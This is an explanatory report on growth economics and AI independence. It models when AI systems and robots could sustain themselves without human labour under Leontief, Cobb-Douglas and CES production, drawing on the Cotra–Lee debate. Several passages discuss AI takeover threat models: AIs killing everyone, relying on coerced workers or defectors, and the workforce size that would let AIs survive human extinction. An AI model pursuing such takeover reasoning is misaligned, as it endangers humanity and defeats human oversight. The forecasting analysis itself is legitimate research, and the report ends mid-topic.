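# Elasticity of substitution and whether AI independence from human labour would come abruptly or gradually

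## What AI independence means and what the elasticity of substitution measures

AI independence is the state in which AI systems and their machines could maintain and reproduce themselves with no human labour. No AI system has reached it. Forecasters use the concept, and growth economics supplies much of the theory for studying how independence might arrive. The central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily production shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If machines are poor substitutes for human labour, an economy could automate nearly every step of production and still halt without people, so independence would come abruptly when the last few steps were automated. If machines are good substitutes, the need for people would fade gradually.

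### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, called this milestone a "self-sufficient AI population". She wanted a more concrete target than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term so loose that people were arguing over whether it had already arrived. Her definition covers the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain all of it. Such a population is self-sufficient if every human could drop dead and "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", by which she means until growth runs into hard physical limits.

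AI independence would require much more than intelligence. Robots under AI control would have to keep the power grid running and repair the buildings that house the chips. For a while the AI population could grow just by making its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. It would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out.

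Cotra's definition also depends on what people have built and installed. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots while people still do that work. If everyone then died, the AI might not build the robots in time, though Cotra allows that it might find a creative solution. She does not expect the gap between ability and use to last long, because she thinks AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers would race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

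Present AI systems depend on human labour. A blog post by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that people run the power plants and replace the parts that break. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires an extremely complicated supply chain with only a few key firms at each step, and much of the know-how is in the heads of engineers who learned it by apprenticeship. An AI that killed everyone now would therefore probably doom itself. AI Impacts concedes that it might work out the whole chain alone, but it would be staking its survival on skills it had never tested. One commenter objected that the author had missed obvious partial remedies by not trying to solve these problems from the AI's side.

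Cotra cares about the milestone because of that link to human extinction. AI systems with long-term goals would need to be self-sufficient before they could do without people entirely. They could do great harm earlier, and she thinks it plausible that AI could take over the world while still relying on people for key physical jobs. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She also expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody can tell how replaceable those workers are.

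### The dispute over the last one per cent

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks these dates are far too early. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra repeated that self-sufficiency is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

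Lee's case rests largely on how slowly machines spread through the physical world. Six years earlier, he had visited a maker of sidewalk delivery robots and concluded that the robots would soon be everywhere. The firm has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. He argued that humanoid robots lack anything like the touch and dexterity of a human hand, wear out quickly and cost a lot to repair. Even once there was a prototype with all the abilities of a person, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years before there were 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Cotra thinks robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do, and AI is improving the brains quickly.

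She then asked him about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand people sustain an AI population by doing unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Lee agreed that AI could run a society of directed humans a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, but he thought it would need tens of millions of people. Cotra clarified that she meant millions of robots would do most of the physical work and people would do only the remainder, as in today's most automated factories. Lee still disagreed, because for many tasks a robot can do 99% of the work but someone has to be there for the other 1%. If a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, someone has to be at that mine. Covering all the mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces would take far more than thousands of people.

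Lee expects humans and robots to "remain complements for a long time". The word comes from economics, where it has an exact meaning.

### Tasks, production functions and the elasticity

A production function describes how much output an economy or a firm gets from each combination of inputs, such as labour, machines and computing power. Many economists who study automation break production down further, into tasks. A task is one step needed to produce an output, done either by people or by machines. The task can stay the same as machines take it over. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the example of tilling the soil, which farmers once did by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now do with a tractor that steers by GPS.

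The automation share, which economists often write as β, is the fraction of tasks that machines can do without people. Jones and Tonetti count only the tasks that firms have handed to machines, which in their model happens once the machine is cheaper than a worker. The two counts differ whenever a machine could do a task but costs more than a worker. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, likewise distinguishes feasible from realised automation, and Cotra makes the same distinction between what AI could do and what people have deployed it to do.

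The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. With X for the quantities of the two inputs and P for their prices:

σ = (percentage change in X₁/X₂) ÷ (percentage change in P₂/P₁)

Suppose machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. If σ is 0.5, firms use 0.5% more machines per worker, but because each machine costs 1% less, their spending on machines falls by about 0.5% relative to spending on wages. If σ is 2, they use 2% more machines per worker, and relative spending on machines rises by about 1%. The elasticity also determines how relative prices respond to changes in quantities. If workers become 1% scarcer relative to machines, their relative wage rises by 1/σ per cent, which is 2% when σ is 0.5. A lower σ therefore means that scarcity of either input raises its relative price more.

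Left and right shoes have an elasticity of about 0. A shop with 1,000 left shoes and 10 right shoes can sell only 10 pairs, however cheap left shoes become. Trammell and Korinek (2020) use this example in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, along with bicycle frames and wheels, since each frame needs two wheels. At an elasticity of 1, spending shares stay constant. For example, a household that always spends a tenth of its income on restaurant meals eats out half as often when the price of a meal doubles. Handmade and factory-made goods have an elasticity well above 1. When the Industrial Revolution made factory goods plentiful, people switched to them so readily that the share of income spent on them rose, even though each item had become cheaper.

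Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Some textbooks use "complements" more loosely, for any two inputs that make each other more productive, which can include substitutes. The threshold of 1 matters because, as Trammell and Korinek note, for production functions with a single fixed elasticity, output requires some of both inputs when σ is 1 or lower. When σ is above 1, some output is still possible without one of the inputs.

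When σ is exactly 1, production still needs some human work, but enough machinery can make up for any reduction short of zero, so there is no minimum number of workers for a given output. When σ is below 1, there is a minimum. Jones and Tonetti call tasks in this range "weak links". Even if the output of every task but one became infinite, the remaining task would still limit total output.

Two different elasticities go by the same name, which complicates nearly everything written on the subject. The task elasticity measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, with the set of automated tasks held fixed. The capital-labour elasticity compares machines as a whole with labour as a whole, so it also reflects tasks passing from people to machines. When wages rise, for example, a supermarket may install self-checkout tills. The shopping still has to be scanned, so the task elasticity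 has not changed, but the shop now uses more machinery and less labour. Jones and Tonetti show that the capital-labour elasticity therefore exceeds the task elasticity once firms have time to automate. If people stopped work overnight, firms would not have that time, so the task elasticity would be the relevant one.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a later edition of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, judge that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is at most 1 today. For them, the central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. This could happen even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is very low, because a machine that can do a given task directly replaces the worker who does it. Once machines can do every task, people and machines are substitutes throughout the economy.

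### How much of the dispute is about substitution

Lee's remark about the mine is a claim about the task elasticity. If robots do 99% of the digging and nobody is there to do the rest, sending another hundred robots does not help. He does not think this holds everywhere, though. He told Cotra that very cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. And if a civilisation needed only a thousand bodies, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. In both examples, having more robots makes up for their lower quality.

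Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from different expectations about how fast the automation share will rise, rather than different values of σ. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the steps that machines cannot yet perform. She does not say that adding more chips and robots will compensate for those steps. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of a job, after which firms hire a person for the rest and scale up the combination. Two people could agree that σ is close to zero and still disagree by 40 years about when machines will master the last task, but they would agree that little independence exists until then.

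The mine also shows that labour can be indivisible, which no elasticity captures. A production function usually treats labour as divisible, so that 1% of the work takes 1% of the hours. But if the work is scattered over thousands of remote sites and arises without warning, each site needs its own person, who may be idle most of the day. An AI population can then need far more people than the hours of work alone would require.

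### Three tests of dependence

Machines' dependence on people can be defined in at least three ways. The zero-human test measures how much the machines could produce if no people worked. It comes closest to Cotra's definition, provided that the output includes replacement chips, robots and power stations. The minimum-workforce test measures how many people are needed to maintain a given output. Cotra wants researchers to track something close to this over time, by mapping the AI supply chain and asking how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. The withdrawal test measures how much output is lost if people suddenly stop working while the machines stay as they are. Restrepo closes his paper with a version of this test. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today,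 but that "we would not be missed" in a world with AGI and abundant computing power.

The same economy can look dependent by one test and nearly independent by another. Suppose machines do everything except a safety inspection, which requires 10,000 people and has no substitute. Without people, output is zero, so the economy is completely dependent by the zero-human test. By the minimum-workforce test it is almost independent, since 10,000 people are a tiny part of the world's population. In a second economy, machines make 90% of output unaided and 50 million people make the rest by hand. Without people, it keeps 90% of its output. Its minimum workforce is 50 million if output must stay at its full level, but zero if output can fall to 90%, so a minimum-workforce figure means little without the level of output it refers to.

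The test that matters depends on the worry. For extinction, the zero-human test is decisive. For an AI takeover with human help, Cotra thinks the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters a great deal, because a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough once the AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people.

The result of a withdrawal test also depends on how long it lasts. If a loss of workers stopped the power grid, output would fall quickly, but losing the people who make chips might take years to have its full effect, since existing processors last five to seven years. A one-month test could therefore make the machines look more independent than they are. It could also make them look less independent, because machines that people never set up to run alone might fail at once but be able to carry on if they had enough time to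 reorganise.

Employment and wages are poor proxies for any of these tests. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which is not. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may go on working for decent pay even though growth no longer depends on them. Conversely, labour might earn a small share of income in an economy that would stop without it, just as an office spends far less on electricity than on salaries but still closes in a blackout. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a similar point about sabotage, such as an attack on the financial system: when a system is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to a single link can cause large losses.

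## Computing independence under Leontief, Cobb-Douglas and CES production

Whether a shortage of workers stops an economy or only slows it depends on how the outputs of different tasks combine. Economists usually describe this with one of three formulas. In the Leontief form, the scarcest task determines output. In the Cobb-Douglas form, more of one task can make up for less of another, but not for its complete absence. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form includes the other two as special cases. These formulas reduce the zero-human test and the minimum-workforce test to short calculations, which give quite different pictures of how abruptly independence would arrive.

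### The task model as a formula

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a continuous range of tasks numbered from 0 to 1. Leaving out the weights they attach to more and less important tasks, output Y is:

Y = Z × [∫₀¹ Yᵢ^ρ di]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, Z is the general level of productivity and σ is the task elasticity. The integral raises the amount of each task to the power ρ and adds up the results, and the outer exponent converts the sum back into units of output. ρ is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches zero and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

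Output in this formula is a kind of average of what the tasks yield, and a lower elasticity brings it closer to the smallest yield. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), which applies the formula to the tasks within a single job, includes a version with two equally important tasks. Suppose one task yields 100 units and the other yields 1. Output is then 1 under Leontief, about 2 at σ = 0.5, 10 under Cobb-Douglas and about 30 at σ = 2. If the weaker task yields nothing, output is zero at any elasticity of 1 or less, but 25 at σ = 2.

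Within each task, Jones and Tonetti let machines and people replace each other perfectly, so Yᵢ is simply what the machines produce plus what the workers produce. In an appendix they simplify further, to build intuition. Machines are equally productive at every task in the automated share β and useless at the rest, while people are equally productive at everything. Machines are also cheap enough that firms use them wherever they can. The economy's K machines then spread evenly over the share β, which gives K/β machines per task, and its L workers spread over the remaining 1 − β. With Z set to 1, and with machines and workers counted in units that make their productivity 1, the three forms are:

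Leontief (σ = 0): Y = the smaller of K/β and L/(1 − β)

Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1): Y = (K/β)^β × (L/(1 − β))^(1 − β)

CES (any other σ): Y = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses an equivalent CES formula. When the elasticity is below 1, output in that formula has an upper bound, however much capital accumulates. Jones and Tonetti consider only elasticities below 1. The extension to higher values, the tests derived below and the resulting figures are this report's own calculations, not published findings.

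The result depends heavily on σ even when inputs are complements. In a talk in May 2026, Jones said that infinite software would make people just 2% richer, because software is 2% of GDP. The CES formula gives that figure when σ is 0.5. By the author's calculation, the gain would be zero under Leontief, 0.9% at σ = 0.3 and about 20% at σ = 0.9. Under Cobb-Douglas, it would be unlimited.

An economy can also be more flexible than any of the firms in it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that, under some additional assumptions, firms with Leontief production functions add up to a CES function for the whole economy, with an elasticity below 1. So a mine that shuts down without its only electrician does not prove that the whole economy's elasticity is zero. The method works for any elasticity below 1, however, so it does not help to choose a value.

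### Output without people

The zero-human test sets L to zero. Under Leontief, output is the smaller of two quantities, one of which is now zero, so output is zero. Under Cobb-Douglas, output is also zero because one of the factors multiplied together is zero. For a CES function with σ below 1, ρ is negative, so zero raised to the power ρ is infinite. The outer exponent is also negative, so it turns the infinite sum into zero output. In all three cases, machines alone produce nothing until β reaches 1, when the human term drops out of the formula and output jumps to K.

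When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the human term is merely zero. The machine term survives:

Y = [β(K/β)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = K × β^(1/ρ − 1) = K × β^(1/(σ − 1))

The same machines would produce K if they could do every task. On their own, they therefore produce a fraction β^(1/(σ − 1)) of that fully automated output.

| Automation share β | σ = 1 or lower | σ = 1.1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
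| 0.5 | 0% | 0.1% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 35% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 90% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Output without people, as a percentage of fully automated output. Author's calculations.*

When machines can do half the tasks, they produce half of fully automated output if σ is 2, but only about a thousandth of it if σ is 1.1. At σ = 1.1, nearly all of the rise in output comes after β, the share of tasks machines can do, passes 0.8. The rise comes later and more abruptly as σ falls towards 1. Machines reach half of fully automated output at β = 0.25 when σ is 3, at 0.5 when σ is 2, at 0.93 when σ is 1.1 and at 0.993 when σ is 1.01.

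The boundary at σ = 1 is therefore less important than it looks. An economy with an elasticity of 1.01 does not strictly need people, yet with 90% of tasks automated it would produce only 0.003% of its potential without them. An observer could not distinguish it from a Cobb-Douglas economy. Independence would approach gradually over most of the range of β only if the elasticity were perhaps 2 or more.

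The cliff is harsher in practice than in the formula, which assumes a continuous range of tasks, so that one missing task has no width and no effect. Jones and Tonetti note in a footnote that their weakest-link rule strictly requires a countable list of tasks. Real economies have such a list, so when σ is 1 or lower, a single essential task that machines cannot do at all holds output without people at zero.

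### The smallest workforce that keeps output going

The minimum-workforce test asks how many people a given output requires. Suppose that σ is below 1 and that machines are so abundant that the automated tasks never hold anything up. As K grows, the machine term in the CES formula shrinks towards zero, because ρ is negative, and only the human term remains:

Y = L × (1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ)), so L/Y = (1 − β)^(1/(1 − σ))

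With no automation, L/Y is 1, so the right-hand side is the fraction of the original workforce that the economy still needs to produce the same output. It is the inverse of Jones and Tonetti's labour productivity term, which rises with automation because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks.

| Automation share β | Leontief (σ = 0) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 37% | 25% |
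| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.14% | 0.01% |

*People needed per unit of output, as a percentage of the original workforce, when machines are abundant. Author's calculations.*

Under Leontief, when β is 0.99, people still do 1% of the tasks and each of those tasks needs as many workers as before, so the workforce falls to 1% of its original size. A higher elasticity reduces it further, because abundant automated tasks can substitute for scarce human ones. At σ = 0.5, each unit of output needs only 1% as much of each human task, so the workforce falls to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. At σ = 0.3, each unit needs about 14% as much, so the workforce falls to 0.14%.

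Machines need not be very abundant for these figures to be roughly right. Suppose the economy has just enough machines to produce its original output if every task were automated. With β at 0.99 and σ at 0.5, it needs 0.5% of the original workforce to produce that output, fifty times the figure in the table. But with twice as many machines it needs 0.02%, and with ten times as many it needs 0.011%.

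A tiny workforce of this kind would be extremely well paid. In the example with twice as many machines, the 0.02% of people who still work would receive about 51% of all income, and with ten times as many machines, workers would receive 90%. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) shows that under Cobb-Douglas, labour's share of costs equals the share of tasks that machines do not do, but that this relation fails under CES. In this example, the Cobb-Douglas share would be 1%. Labour's share can therefore be high even when the dependent workforce is very small.

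Because the formula is a power law, it can also start from the present rather than from a world without machines. Each time the share of tasks that people do falls by a factor of 10, the workforce falls by a factor of 10 under Leontief, about 27 at σ = 0.3 and 100 at σ = 0.5. Getting from 10 million people, roughly the low end of Cotra's guess for today, to the 1,000 of her weaker milestone would require machines to take over all but one in 10,000 of the remaining human tasks under Leontief, all but one in about 630 at σ = 0.3, and all but one in 100 at σ = 0.5. These figures treat labour as divisible, so work scattered over sites like Lee's mine would need more people.

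Because Cobb-Douglas sets no minimum workforce when machines are unlimited, the test needs a finite stock K. With the original output again as the target, the formula gives:

L = (1 − β) × (β/K)^(β/(1 − β))

Suppose that 90% of tasks are automated (β = 0.9) and the original workforce was 100 million. If the stock of machines, K, is just enough to produce the target output under full automation, the economy needs about 3.9 million people. Doubling the machines divides this number by 2⁹, or 512, which leaves about 7,600. If 99% of tasks are automated (β = 0.99), doubling the machines divides the number of people needed by 2⁹⁹, and the economy then needs far less than a billionth of a second of one person's time per year.

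That last figure is not credible, because it assumes that machines doing other tasks can make up for almost any shortage in the last 1%. No engineer would expect a power station to run with a trillionth of the inspections it needs. Still, by the minimum-workforce test, a Cobb-Douglas economy with β at 0.99 is independent for all practical purposes, although it produces nothing without people.

When σ is above 1, the required workforce can fall to zero before automation is complete. At σ = 2 and β = 0.9, an economy with just enough machines to produce the target output under full automation needs 2.6% of its original workforce, but with 11% more machines it needs no workers.

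So the workforce shrinks gradually even under Leontief, the least flexible form, but strict independence still comes abruptly, even under Cobb-Douglas. This matters for worries about AI takeover because the number of necessary people could fall smoothly from a million to a thousand without changing whether the machines could survive human extinction.

### Whether machines can replace themselves

Positive output is not enough for independence. Machines wear out, and an AI population that produced less than it needed for replacements would slowly run down. Trammell and Korinek, in a 2025 revision of their review, describe the growth of self-replicating capital with a simple equation:

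yearly change in machines = sAK − dK

A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that goes into building machines and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. In their equation, capital can already stand in for labour in making more capital. To allow for partial automation, multiply A by the result of the zero-human test. Machines without people then grow at this yearly rate:

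growth = s × A × β^(1/(σ − 1)) − d, for σ above 1

Suppose a fully automated economy makes 0.5 machines per machine-year, a figure assumed for illustration, and reinvests everything, so that s is 1. Suppose also that 20% of machines wear out each year, which fits a working life of about five years, the low end of the range that AI Impacts gives for graphics processors.

| Automation share β | σ = 1 or lower | σ = 1.1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
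|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20% | −20% | +5% | +15% |
| 0.9 | −20% | −3% | +25% | +27% |
| 0.99 | −20% | +25% | +29.5% | +29.7% |
| 1 | +30% | +30% | +30% | +30% |

*Yearly growth of the machine stock without people. Author's calculations.*

The stock starts to grow once β exceeds (d/A)^(σ − 1), or 0.4^(σ − 1) with these numbers. This critical share is 0.16 at σ = 3, 0.40 at σ = 2 and about 0.91 at σ = 1.1. When σ is 1 or less, growth jumps from −20% to +30% when β reaches 1. Without people, the machine stock would halve about every three years if β were just below 1, but double in less than three years once β reached 1.

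With σ above 1, output without people rises smoothly with β, but the reproduction condition creates a threshold at which the machines can maintain themselves. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency refers to this threshold. At σ = 2, it is far from full automation and depends heavily on how productive the machines are. If fully automated output were 0.25 machines per machine-year instead of 0.5, the critical share would double from 0.40 to 0.80. At σ = 1.1, the same change would raise it only from 0.91 to 0.98. If a fully automated economy made fewer than 0.2 machines per machine-year, the stock of machines would shrink at any automation share and any elasticity.

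The relevant tasks are those involved in making and running machines. Trammell and Korinek note that self-replicating capital can drive rapid growth even if capital is a poorer substitute for labour in producing consumer goods. In one example, machines reproduce without labour, while machines and people together produce consumer goods under a Cobb-Douglas function. Labour's share in making consumer goods then stays constant as the machine stock grows, because people remain essential for services such as haircuts and restaurant meals. This economy would still be independent in Cotra's sense, because an AI population wouldn't need those services. An elasticity or automation share for the whole economy can therefore be the wrong input to the formula.

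Natural resources are finite, which is a common objection to self-replicating growth. Trammell and Korinek reply that resources earn less than 5% of income and that this share is not appreciably rising. If resources enter production in Cobb-Douglas form with a 5% share, each machine produces less as the number of machines grows, and the stock eventually settles at a constant size. With the illustrative numbers, it would grow to about 90 million times its initial size, by the author's calculation. The exact multiple means little, but it suggests that this kind of scarcity would limit the eventual size of an AI population far more than its ability to get started. A resource with no good substitute could limit growth much sooner.

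### When machines do the last tasks badly

In the table, growth at β = 1 is 30% whatever the elasticity. Bayesian Investor makes a similar point in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises Jones's forecasts of slow growth. He argues that the elasticity "ceases to matter once the weak links are no longer human labor", so he pays more attention to how fast automation proceeds and when general-purpose robots arrive. He expects weak links to remain after 2030, but mostly in things like energy.

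His claim holds exactly only if machines are equally good at every task. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, productivity varies from task to task, so the elasticity still matters at β = 1 because it determines how much the tasks machines do worst limit total output.

Suppose that machines do 99% of tasks at full productivity and the last 1% very badly. Under Leontief, with no people, the economy must assign enough machines to the last 1% to keep pace with the rest. If machines are 100 times less productive on those tasks, total output is about half what it would be at full productivity on every task. Each machine then produces about 0.25 new machines a year, which is more than the 0.2 lost to wear. The machine stock can maintain itself as long as machines are no more than about 150 times less productive on the last tasks than on the others. At σ = 0.5, the limit is about 3,500 times. These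 are also the author's calculations, from the general form of the model.

The cliff at β = 1 therefore depends on treating each task as one that machines either can or cannot do. If their productivity on the last tasks instead rises gradually from zero, so does output without people, even under Leontief. Lee's robots that break down every week fit this gradual case, whereas his remote mine fits the cliff, provided that no robot can do the remaining work at any speed.

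This kind of independence would be hard to see while people were available to work. A robot 150 times less productive on one task than on its other tasks would rarely be cheaper than a worker, so firms would keep employing people and the measured automation share would stay at 99%. If the people then disappeared, about 60% of all machines would have to move to the last 1% of tasks. The withdrawal test covers whether the economy could survive long enough to move them.

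### The self-replication condition of Ray and Mookherjee

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, study an economy in which robots can technically do every task from the start. Whether firms will actually use robots to make robots depends on what they call the self-replication condition.

In their model, making robot services takes ordinary machine capital and a set of tasks, which people or robots can perform. One unit of robot services does as much of a task as ν units of human labour. In the CES version with a single kind of task, α is the weight on machine capital, and the condition is:

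either σ ≥ 1, or σ < 1 and ν > (1 − α)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Their worked example sets σ and α to one half, so robots must be more than half as productive as people. With unlimited machine capital, the robot sector in this example turns each unit of task into two units of robot services. A unit of robot services supplies ν units of task and so yields 2ν units of new robot services, which is more than the unit used up only when ν is above one half. If α stays at one half, the threshold rises to about 0.74 at σ = 0.3 and to 1 under Leontief, by the author's calculation.

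This is consistent with the zero-human test because σ measures different things in Ray and Mookherjee's model and the task model. An elasticity of 1 guarantees self-replication in Ray and Mookherjee's model, but in the task model it rules out production without people unless automation is complete. In the task model, σ describes how well automated tasks make up for tasks that only people can do. Ray and Mookherjee's model has no such tasks, and its σ describes how well machine capital makes up for tasks in general. Their condition applies to an economy that has already reached β = 1 in technical terms, and it concerns whether robots are productive enough to support their own production.

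Satisfying the condition also does not mean that the machines could replace their own wear. Suppose that ν is 0.6 in the worked example, well above the threshold, and that one period is a year. Machines and robots without people would then make only about 0.05 new machines per machine each year, a quarter of what 20% wear requires. By the author's calculation, ν would have to reach 0.98 for them to break even. Ray and Mookherjee address this with a separate condition for long-run growth, which requires the return on capital after wear to be high enough that some patient households keep saving. If those households did not discount the future at all, the condition would require only that a machine produce more than its own wear.

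If self-replication holds and the economy grows, every growing sector moves towards full automation and labour's share of income falls towards zero, under fairly general assumptions about what people buy. The process can be slow, because firms may not yet have automated some sectors at any given date. If self-replication fails, people are still needed to make robots. Rising wages then push up the price of robots, which weakens the incentive to automate anything else, and under broad conditions labour permanently keeps a positive share of income. In this theory, a sharp condition determines whether independence ever becomes economic, but the transition is gradual.

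Trammell and Korinek give an even simpler case of a sharp start. Equipment and labour combine in Cobb-Douglas form, but firms can also build robots that replace labour perfectly, at a fixed cost. Firms build none while wages are low. As equipment accumulates, wages rise, and once the ratio of capital to workers passes a critical value, robots become profitable and capital and labour become perfect substitutes at the margin. The share of tasks that firms have automated can therefore start to rise because wages have risen, even if machines have not become more capable.

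### Thresholds and slopes

The table assumes that machines are equally productive at every task they can do and useless at the others.

| Form | Output without people | People needed for a given output | Machine stock without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief (σ = 0) | Threshold at β = 1 | Slope, in proportion to 1 − β | Threshold at β = 1 |
| CES with σ between 0 and 1 | Threshold at β = 1 | Steeper slope, (1 − β)^(1/(1 − σ)) when machines are abundant | Threshold at β = 1 |
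| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Threshold at β = 1 | Very steep slope that depends on the number of machines and reaches zero only at β = 1 | Threshold at β = 1 |
| CES with σ above 1 | Slope, β^(1/(σ − 1)), close to a threshold when σ is near 1 | Slope that can reach zero before β = 1 | Growth rises along a slope and turns positive at β = (d/A)^(σ − 1) if all output is reinvested |

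## Computing and checking the effect of a sudden loss of human workers

The withdrawal test measures the output lost when people suddenly stop working. It needs less information than the zero-human and minimum-workforce tests because it can be calculated from the elasticity of substitution, the fraction of people who leave and labour's share of costs, without the automation share or the productivity of each machine. These three quantities are enough to work out when a small labour share is a sign of independence and when it is misleading. Evidence from an earthquake and from firms' everyday purchases gives some idea of how flexible real production is.

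### From cost shares to lost output

Jones and Tonetti show that their task model reduces to a production function with two inputs:

Y = [(BK)^ρ + (AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

B and A measure how productive the K machines and L workers are, and their values already reflect which tasks firms have automated. If firms pay each input what one more unit of it would add to output, the shares of costs that go to machines and labour are:

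s_K = (BK/Y)^ρ and s_L = (AL/Y)^ρ

These shares add up to 1. Now cut the workforce to a fraction ε of its original size and change nothing else. The human term in the production function changes by a factor of ε^ρ. Dividing new output by old output gives the fraction that the economy keeps:

output kept = [s_K + s_L × ε^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Under Cobb-Douglas the formula becomes ε^(s_L), and under Leontief it becomes ε. The step from Jones and Tonetti's shares to this formula and the resulting figures below are the author's own calculations.

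The σ in the formula is the task elasticity, because A and B stay constant only if no tasks pass from people to machines. The formula also assumes that the remaining workers can move to the human tasks where they are most needed.

### When people earn 1% of income

Suppose labour earns 1% of income, machines earn 99%, and 99.9% of workers leave, so ε is 0.001. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and ε^ρ is 1,000. The human term in the brackets rises from 0.01 to 10, which brings the sum to 10.99. Raising that to the power −1 leaves 9% of the original output.

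| Workers who leave | Leontief (σ = 0) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 61% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 7% | 50% | 95% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 9% | 93% | 98% |
| Everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

*Output kept when labour earns 1% of income, as a percentage of original output. Author's calculations.*

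If the labour share is 1% and 99.9% of workers leave, the economy could lose almost all of its output or almost none, depending on the elasticity of substitution. Most of the change occurs between elasticities of 0.5 and 0.8, where the share of output that remains rises from 9% to 83%.

The labour share is a reliable guide to the effect of small losses because, unless σ is zero, the first few workers to leave reduce output by about as much as they earned. Gosselin (2026) derives a similar result for whole industries in *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks*. To a first approximation, a shock to an industry's productivity changes GDP in proportion to the industry's sales, and substitution matters only once the shock is large. If customers cannot easily do without the industry's product, they spend a larger share of their budgets on it as it becomes scarce, which magnifies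 the fall in GDP.

Labour would become more important in the same way. At σ = 0.5, the 0.1% of workers who stayed would receive 91% of the remaining income, and each would earn about 8,300 times as much as before. The original 1% share reflected an economy with plenty of workers. At σ = 2, labour's share would instead fall to 0.03%.

As in the zero-human test, output without people is zero unless σ is above 1. If it is, the economy keeps a fraction s_K^(σ/(σ − 1)) of its output, which is 98% at σ = 2, 90% at σ = 1.1 and 36% at σ = 1.01. Under Cobb-Douglas, if a workforce of a billion shrank to one person, the economy would keep 81% of its output, and it would lose the rest when the last person left.

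A small labour share therefore shows that the economy depends little on people only if σ is near or above 1. If σ is 1 or slightly below, it shows only that the economy could manage with very few people, not with none.

In today's economy, the elasticity makes much less difference. Labour's share in the American private business sector averaged 65% between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. If half the workers left, output would fall to 50% of its original level under Leontief, 61% at σ = 0.5, 64% under Cobb-Douglas and 66% at σ = 2. None of these falls amounts to the collapse that Restrepo predicts if half of us stopped working. A collapse would require something the formula leaves out, such as workers who cannot do each other's jobs. If the half who left included everyone able to run the power grid, an essential human task would drop to zero, and total output would also drop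 to zero at an elasticity of 1 or less.

### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the resulting tsunami devastated north-eastern Japan. Japanese manufacturing output fell by roughly 15 percentage points within a month and did not return to trend until July. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) used the disaster to study how well factories in the United States coped without Japanese parts. It concentrated on the American subsidiaries of Japanese multinationals. Inputs from Japan made up nearly 22% of these firms' costs, compared with 1% for other firms.

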